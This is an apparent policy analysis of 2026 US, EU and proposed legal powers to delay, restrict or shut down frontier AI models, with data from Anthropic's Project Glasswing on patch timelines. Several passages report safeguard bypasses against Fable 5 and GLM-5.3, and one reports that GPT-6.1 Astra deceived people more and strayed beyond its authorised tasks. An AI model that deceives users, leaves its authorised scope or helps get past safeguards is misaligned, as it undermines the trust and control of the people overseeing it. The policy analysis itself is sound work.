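| Public release | Internal use and previews for partners | EU AI Act; China's launch check; informal requests in the US |
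| Foreign access | Use by the country's own nationals, if the provider can identify them | US export controls |
| Continued operation | Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded | EU withdrawal or recall; AI Kill Switch Act order (proposed) |

For open-weight models, powers to delay or halt are most useful before release. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls help only at certain chokepoints.

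### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had approved the release.

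On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

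*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

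If those tests are accurate, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence against it. Officials may still have had reason to act fast, because a broader bypass would have given the public Mythos 5's hacking ability, and three days after the launch it was hard to be sure that Amazon's method would stay narrow.

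The government lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 it sent a second letter allowing certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5, but it kept the licence requirement on Fable 5. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, just under three weeks after switching it off.

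In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI considered the old safeguards that strong, the case for the withdrawal looks weaker. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them and computing power for their research. It does not say in its announcement whether officials had made any of this a condition.

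Part of the difficulty was that nobody had an agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak (a method of bypassing a model's safeguards). Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon method would score very low on the first criterion. A government could use such a scale to set a threshold for action in advance, although developers and officials would still argue over the scores.

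### How export law came to cover a chatbot

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

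Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

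Both grounds are open to challenge. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter does not identify one. Earlier officials had tried to control model weights, but not a model offered as a service, and a customer who sends Fable 5 a question does not receive its weights.

The department also told industry in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions remain on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, so it is an awkward basis for a licence requirement that also covered people from other countries, such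 as Canada.

The government's case is strongest on the facts, where Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of a military-intelligence risk some basis in the public record. The firm also suggests a narrower reading of the letter, as a concern about what these particular models could produce rather than a claim of authority over AI models in general.

On either reading, the letter affected the internal operations of American companies. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that this can apply when a foreign employee uses an internal tool that sends prompts to a controlled model in the background. A company could therefore need a licence even if no one there had opened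 Claude.

In a bipartisan *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the Act requires. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

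Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the US government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. A week later the government withdrew the controls, which let it argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Courts may therefore never review a short-lived order, even if it was unlawful.

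### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI's delay involved no public order. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

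The next day, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI said it had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, was limiting the launch at the government's request, and had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

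OpenAI agreed to the delay but did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The company said it accepted the short-term step because it seemed the best way to reach a broad launch within weeks. The administration cleared that launch on July 8, 12 days after the preview began.

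In Anthropic's case, the department had cited a statute and threatened penalties, so the company knew which legal power it faced and a customer could sue. OpenAI mentioned only a request in its announcement. A request is less forceful but much harder to challenge, because there is no order for a court to strike down.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that although no single step created a licensing system, together the steps gave the administration control over the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries that with unchecked discretion, a president could approve a favoured company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give one political party's committee early access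 before an election, and do either in secret.

Adam Conner, who wrote it, returned to the subject in Lawfare in October with *The Many Open Questions*. Conner (2026) notes that because the August framework is still secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK's AI Security Institute has an obvious interest in the second question.

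The criticism also comes from the right. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning technology think tank, published a post by a writer who had predicted earlier in June that the executive order would become an involuntary preapproval system. After Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that prediction was correct.

A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves private companies' releases, and said that any testing is voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in the same report said almost the opposite. One expected that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future previews, under a new clearinghouse for software flaws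 called Gold Eagle.

The official's answer was untrue for Anthropic between June 12 and June 30, because the company needed a literal licence. For the industry as a whole, "licensing" is less exact. A licensing law normally makes everyone apply, sets a standard and punishes those who go ahead without permission, and no published American rule does this for frontier models. Developers do have a recent example of what can happen to a company whose model alarms officials. The real test would be a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway. GPT-5.6 wasn't such a test because OpenAI agreed to the request.

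The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the same problem with testing. If officials and a developer still disagree after 30 days, the developer can apparently release the model but risks legal and financial retaliation. Anthropic had reason to take that risk seriously because the Defense Department had designated it a "supply chain risk" in February after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. A court later temporarily blocked the designation. Some observers suspected that the export controls were part of the same dispute. The administration's allies denied it, and the timing alone doesn't show who is right.

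Government purchasing could also turn a voluntary test into a requirement. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how an agency can first give bidders a better score if their model has been through the government's process, and later make the process a minimum condition. Contractors would then demand the same of their own suppliers. Similarly, FedRAMP, a federal security review for cloud services, began as guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and eventually entered statute. This pressure builds slowly, so it couldn't have switched off a model within hours.

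### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would also license independent verifiers, offers the most detailed replacement for improvised controls. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office sets out the procedure:

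1. A warning reaches the Secretary. If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours.
2. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary can issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
3. A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
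4. The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit.
5. The Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets its stated conditions or the risk has passed.

Congress would receive a copy of every order. A company that violated one could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A provisional order followed by a final one could hold a model back for 135 days, about seven times as long as Fable 5 was unavailable, before the Secretary had to make a new finding.

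The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon in a way that is "not otherwise publicly available", committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

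The Amazon bypass would probably have failed this test. If eight other models could write the same exploit code, the help Fable 5 gave was already publicly available. The Secretary might have won a provisional order by arguing that a broader bypass was likely to follow, but would then have had to defend that claim at a hearing.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like an attempt to prevent another June 12. But Lutnick's letter relied on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could describe the concern in those terms and argue that export law still applies.

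### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, a week after Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an intrusion. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown, depending on how serious an incident was. Fines could reach $20 million a day. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement, criticises the government for having to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic and describes duties to report incidents and preserve forensic records.

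Throttling could improve on an all-or-nothing order. A government might limit how many agents a model can run at once, or block its cyber functions, while a hospital continues to use it for paperwork. But a shutdown power is useful only if someone knows which system is causing the trouble. In July, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect its own tests to the attack. The duty to keep records could therefore matter as much as the power to shut a model down. A developer also can't shut down copies that others run from stolen weights.

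Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published on October 16 and The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

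The draft is consistent with Anthropic's June 12 statement supporting a government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. It also suits Anthropic's interests, since two of its models have just been switched off. The most important practical difference is whether a model stays available during the legal dispute. The FRONTIER Act allows it to be off while the developer seeks a hearing, whereas under Anthropic's draft it apparently stays available until the government persuades a judge. If a court took three weeks to rule, a dangerous model would remain in use for that time under Anthropic's draft, while a harmless one could be unavailable for as long under the FRONTIER Act. Which error is worse depends on the model, and judges can issue emergency orders within hours when the evidence is ready.

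### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also tries to take copies already supplied out of use. Although these are worded as requests, a provider that ignores one risks the same fine as a provider that refuses an evaluation.

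The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can first open a structured dialogue with the provider and, if the provider offers adequate commitments, make them binding and close the matter. Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before a decision, unless it is too urgent to wait. They can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

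This procedure suits a problem that develops over months. It has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, so a restriction could last until the Commission lifts it or a court annuls it. The Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but people elsewhere can continue to use it, including people who want to attack a European hospital.

| Power | Trigger | Duration | Burden of proof | Review |
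|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 export-control letter | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Until further notice | Company has to apply for a licence | Lawsuit over statutory authority |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days provisional; 90 days final, renewable | Secretary of Commerce must justify the order | Fast hearing, then federal courts |
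| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | System that can cause catastrophic harm | No limit in the sponsors' summary | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Not specified in the sponsors' summary |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | Depends on the court's order | Government must convince a court | A court decides before the model is blocked |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Breach of duties, or serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | No fixed limit | Commission must state its grounds | EU courts |

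### Proposals for a general pause

Some campaigners want governments to stop a whole class of development, whether or not a particular model has failed a test. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The labs carried on, and no government imposed one. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) asked for a longer ban, on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

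Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, have drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

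The cluster limit is so low because breaking the ban with that few chips would take years. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training software might use 40% of that. Sixteen chips would then manage 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Anyone who wanted to break the ban faster would need a bigger cluster, which is easier to find.

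Inspectors would still have to check what the registered chips were doing. Shavit (2023) proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that each chip regularly save a compressed record of the weights it is working on. The developer would keep a full log of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, compare their records with the log and rerun short stretches of training to see whether the results matched.

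Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs. This assumes that inspectors know about all the chips, so the method would fail if the developer had a hidden data centre. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory and look for unexplained demand for electricity.

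More efficient methods are a harder problem than hidden chips, because fine-tuning, distillation and better algorithms would all let developers do more below any fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues propose banning some kinds of research, but inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than chips. Exchanging training logs might also expose trade secrets, unless the checking equipment revealed only whether a run was legal.

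Critics object that a country that pauses alone falls behind. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who wrote after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". This is a strong argument against a unilateral American pause but a weaker one against a treaty, which would aim to bind rivals too. No such treaty is in force, and a formal one would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate.

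### Limits in American law

According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the June executive order invokes no statute for a licensing system, and courts would quickly stop a president who tried to run one without statutory authority. The Supreme Court set the basic rule in 1952, when it held that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

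Recent Supreme Court rulings make a creative reading of an old statute riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. A judge deciding whether a chat with Fable 5 is an "export" would therefore not have to accept the Commerce Department's answer, especially since the department has changed its interpretation. The government would reply that courts traditionally give presidents more discretion on national security.

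Export law also shields the department from some legal challenges. Congress exempted most action under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. A company therefore generally can't challenge an export control as arbitrary, as it could with most regulations. It can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which helps explain why Legion's complaint focuses on statutory authority.

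A new licensing law would settle the question of authority, but the ordinary limits on rulemaking would probably apply. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its choices well enough to survive a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules, which is fast by federal standards, but OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra in less time. A sensible law would therefore put the procedure and the legal test in the statute and let officials update technical thresholds by rule. Mayer Brown suggests that, without new legislation, the department could publish a temporary export classification with technical criteria, so that developers would at least know which capabilities cause concern.

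The First Amendment also limits these powers, because American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. An order against an open-weight model similarly loses its purpose once people have copied the weights.

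The closest precedent is a challenge in the 1990s by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to an export-control rule that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, since programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that decision. The government then relaxed the rule, and the case ended without a final answer on whether the restriction was constitutional.

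Model weights may be different, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn an idea. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the question unsettled but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. The government probably has a stronger case for suspending a commercial service over its hacking ability than for forbidding a researcher to publish weights. Its case would be weakest if officials objected to the opinions in a model's answers.

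If courts did treat a model as speech, the procedures in the table would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act quickly, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft comes closest to that standard. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary but leaves the developer to bring the challenge, and its 45-day provisional order might be too long. The June 12 letter would probably have failed that test because it had no end date and required Anthropic to apply for permission.

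### A delay that no government ordered

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September without any reported government order. It had planned to release the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

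American officials might not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra even if they had tested it. The June order's benchmark covers only hacking, and a model can deceive its users without being unusually good at hacking. Poor alignment scores also might not count as an imminent catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI could act on weaker evidence because it didn't have to prove anything to a court and had a successor on the way.

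The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the cost were higher, for instance if a competitor had just released something better and no replacement was ready. OpenAI also set the standard that the model failed, and could have lowered it without asking anyone. Anthropic had no such choice in June, when it received an order it thought was a mistake and complied within hours.

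## How much time a delay gives defenders

Delaying a model's release protects a hospital or a water company only if someone uses the time to find the flaws that the model could exploit, write fixes and get them installed. The best evidence of what defenders can do with such a head start comes from Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic began voluntarily in April 2026, two months before the US government first delayed a model.

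### From a flaw to an installed fix

A flaw that an attacker could use is called a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it is an exploit. Defenders with early access to a strong model work through five steps:

1. The model searches a program's code and produces a list of possible vulnerabilities.
2. Security researchers check which ones are real, how serious they are and whether anyone has already reported them.
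3. The researchers send a private report to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers if the software is open-source.
4. The maintainers write a fix, or patch, and release it.
5. Everyone who runs the program installs the new version.

AI has made finding vulnerabilities much faster, but people still do most of the remaining work. By convention, whoever finds a vulnerability keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update.

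A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers users who have not yet installed it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to build exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but a hospital may have to wait months for a supplier to approve a new version of its imaging software, and during that wait the published patch can leave the hospital in more danger than before.

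### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

On April 7, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. These were launch partners and, according to Anthropic, over 40 others. Anthropic wanted them to use the model's hacking ability for defence before similar models spread. It acknowledged in its technical post that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found by then were still unpatched.

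The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 they had together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (those rated high or critical). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The effect soon appeared in public records. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities disclosed by notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

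Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, including wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw, but devices are protected only once they get the update.

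Few of the open-source findings have got that far. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

| Open-source vulnerabilities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
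| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and patched 532 vulnerabilities, so the number of unresolved reports roughly tripled to 4,458. Some of those reports are probably wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the total without an independent check. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repaired their own code did better because they didn't have to persuade an outside volunteer to do it. In three weeks, customers used Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

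*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix the roughly 33,000 candidates that nobody has reported to them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. Anthropic's list of individual findings shows 217 fixes while its summary shows 629, which is harder to explain. On the lower figure, maintainers have patched about 4% of the reports.

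VulnCheck's other evidence raises doubts about the quality of the findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same findings serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service that sends findings without human review. They confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine.

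VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. But the count would also be low if a head start had let defenders fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June, combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits for known flaws, so the results are good evidence of a jump in exploitation ability.

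The evidence on finding flaws is weaker because no benchmark was hard enough to measure it properly. Epoch AI looked instead at serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations, which rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl's code, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview reported one minor vulnerability and four false positives.

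Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Some partners were more impressed. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save people time.

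This split strengthens the argument for delay. If older public models can already find many of the flaws, defenders can start work without the new model, while attackers lack its stronger ability to turn flaws into attacks. It also means defenders had less reason to wait for an invitation to Glasswing.

### A simple model of the head start

A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, makes the effect of timing clearer. Let *D* be the length of the ordered delay and *R* the time until attackers can get an equal model elsewhere. The useful window, *W*, is the shorter of the two. If half of the exposed systems that still need a patch get one every *h* days, then:

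share patched = 1 − 2^(−*W*/*h*)

If defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days (*h* = 60), a 30-day delay gives them time to patch 29% of all vulnerable systems, and a 90-day delay 65%. But if a rival releases an equally capable model after 45 days, defenders will have patched about 41% before attackers can use it, even if the order lasts 90 days.

A realistic *h* is hard to choose. In May, Anthropic said that a serious vulnerability took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported, so that average presumably leaves out the slow cases. The later figures suggest a much longer time. If every patch counted by November fixed a flaw reported by May 22, 967 of the 1,499 flaws still open on that date would remain 164 days later, which gives a half-life of about 260 days. Some patches must have fixed flaws reported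 later, which would make the true half-life longer, while false reports and uncounted fixes would make it shorter.

| Useful window | *h* = 14 days | *h* = 60 days | *h* = 260 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days, the length of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview | 45% | 13% | 3% |
| 30 days, the most the June order allows | 77% | 29% | 8% |
| 140 days, roughly from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3's open weights | Over 99% | 80% | 31% |
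| 200 days, a lag of 6 to 7 months | Over 99% | 90% | 41% |

Even the last column may be too optimistic, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release the fix, not when users install it. The formula also assumes that patches start arriving on the first day. If defenders need two weeks to find a flaw and write the patch, a 30-day delay leaves 16 days for installation, which protects 17% of systems when *h* = 60. A 12-day delay protects none.

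Real systems also differ in importance. Updating the servers of one large cloud company may protect millions of people, while updating the same number of forgotten home routers protects far fewer. The percentages may therefore understate the value of a short delay if defenders start with the most important systems.

### What closes the window early

Most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber ability. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

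Individual releases show a similar pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same cyber ability as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in NIST's exploit tests in July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August.

How close GLM-5.3 comes to Mythos Preview depends on the test. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model but still behind the leaders. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple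 techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but anyone with the weights can check the claim.

Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigations take time and attackers rarely reveal which model they used.

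In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic later judged that the first comparable model without strong safeguards had arrived in under three months. Other closed models arrived even sooner. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, but a model behind an API helps attackers less if its safeguards work.

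The time a delay gives defenders depends on how soon the fastest rival catches up. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. If each had an independent 10% chance of matching an American model within 90 days, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. In reality, their chances aren't independent, because the developers read the same papers and learn from one another's releases.

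Rivals can also shorten the lag by distilling a stronger model, which means training their own model on a large number of its answers. A preview limited to vetted partners makes those answers harder to collect than a public release would. Safeguards that block only hacking requests help less, because a rival can still learn from the model's ordinary programming work.

Theft of the model's weights could end the defenders' head start immediately. The thief wouldn't need to match the developer's research, and could remove the safeguards. Defenders might not learn of the theft, so they could keep planning as if they still had months to prepare.

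Defenders can run out of time to fix a particular flaw even if no rival has caught up, because a less capable model may find the same bug. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this as a reason for cutting its own disclosure period for serious vulnerabilities from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. VulnCheck's count of duplicates in Anthropic's list rose from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November, though part of the increase may reflect late bookkeeping. A shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers. Anthropic accepts that some critical infrastructure can't be fixed in 30 days and plans to agree separate timetables for those cases.

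### Making better use of the time

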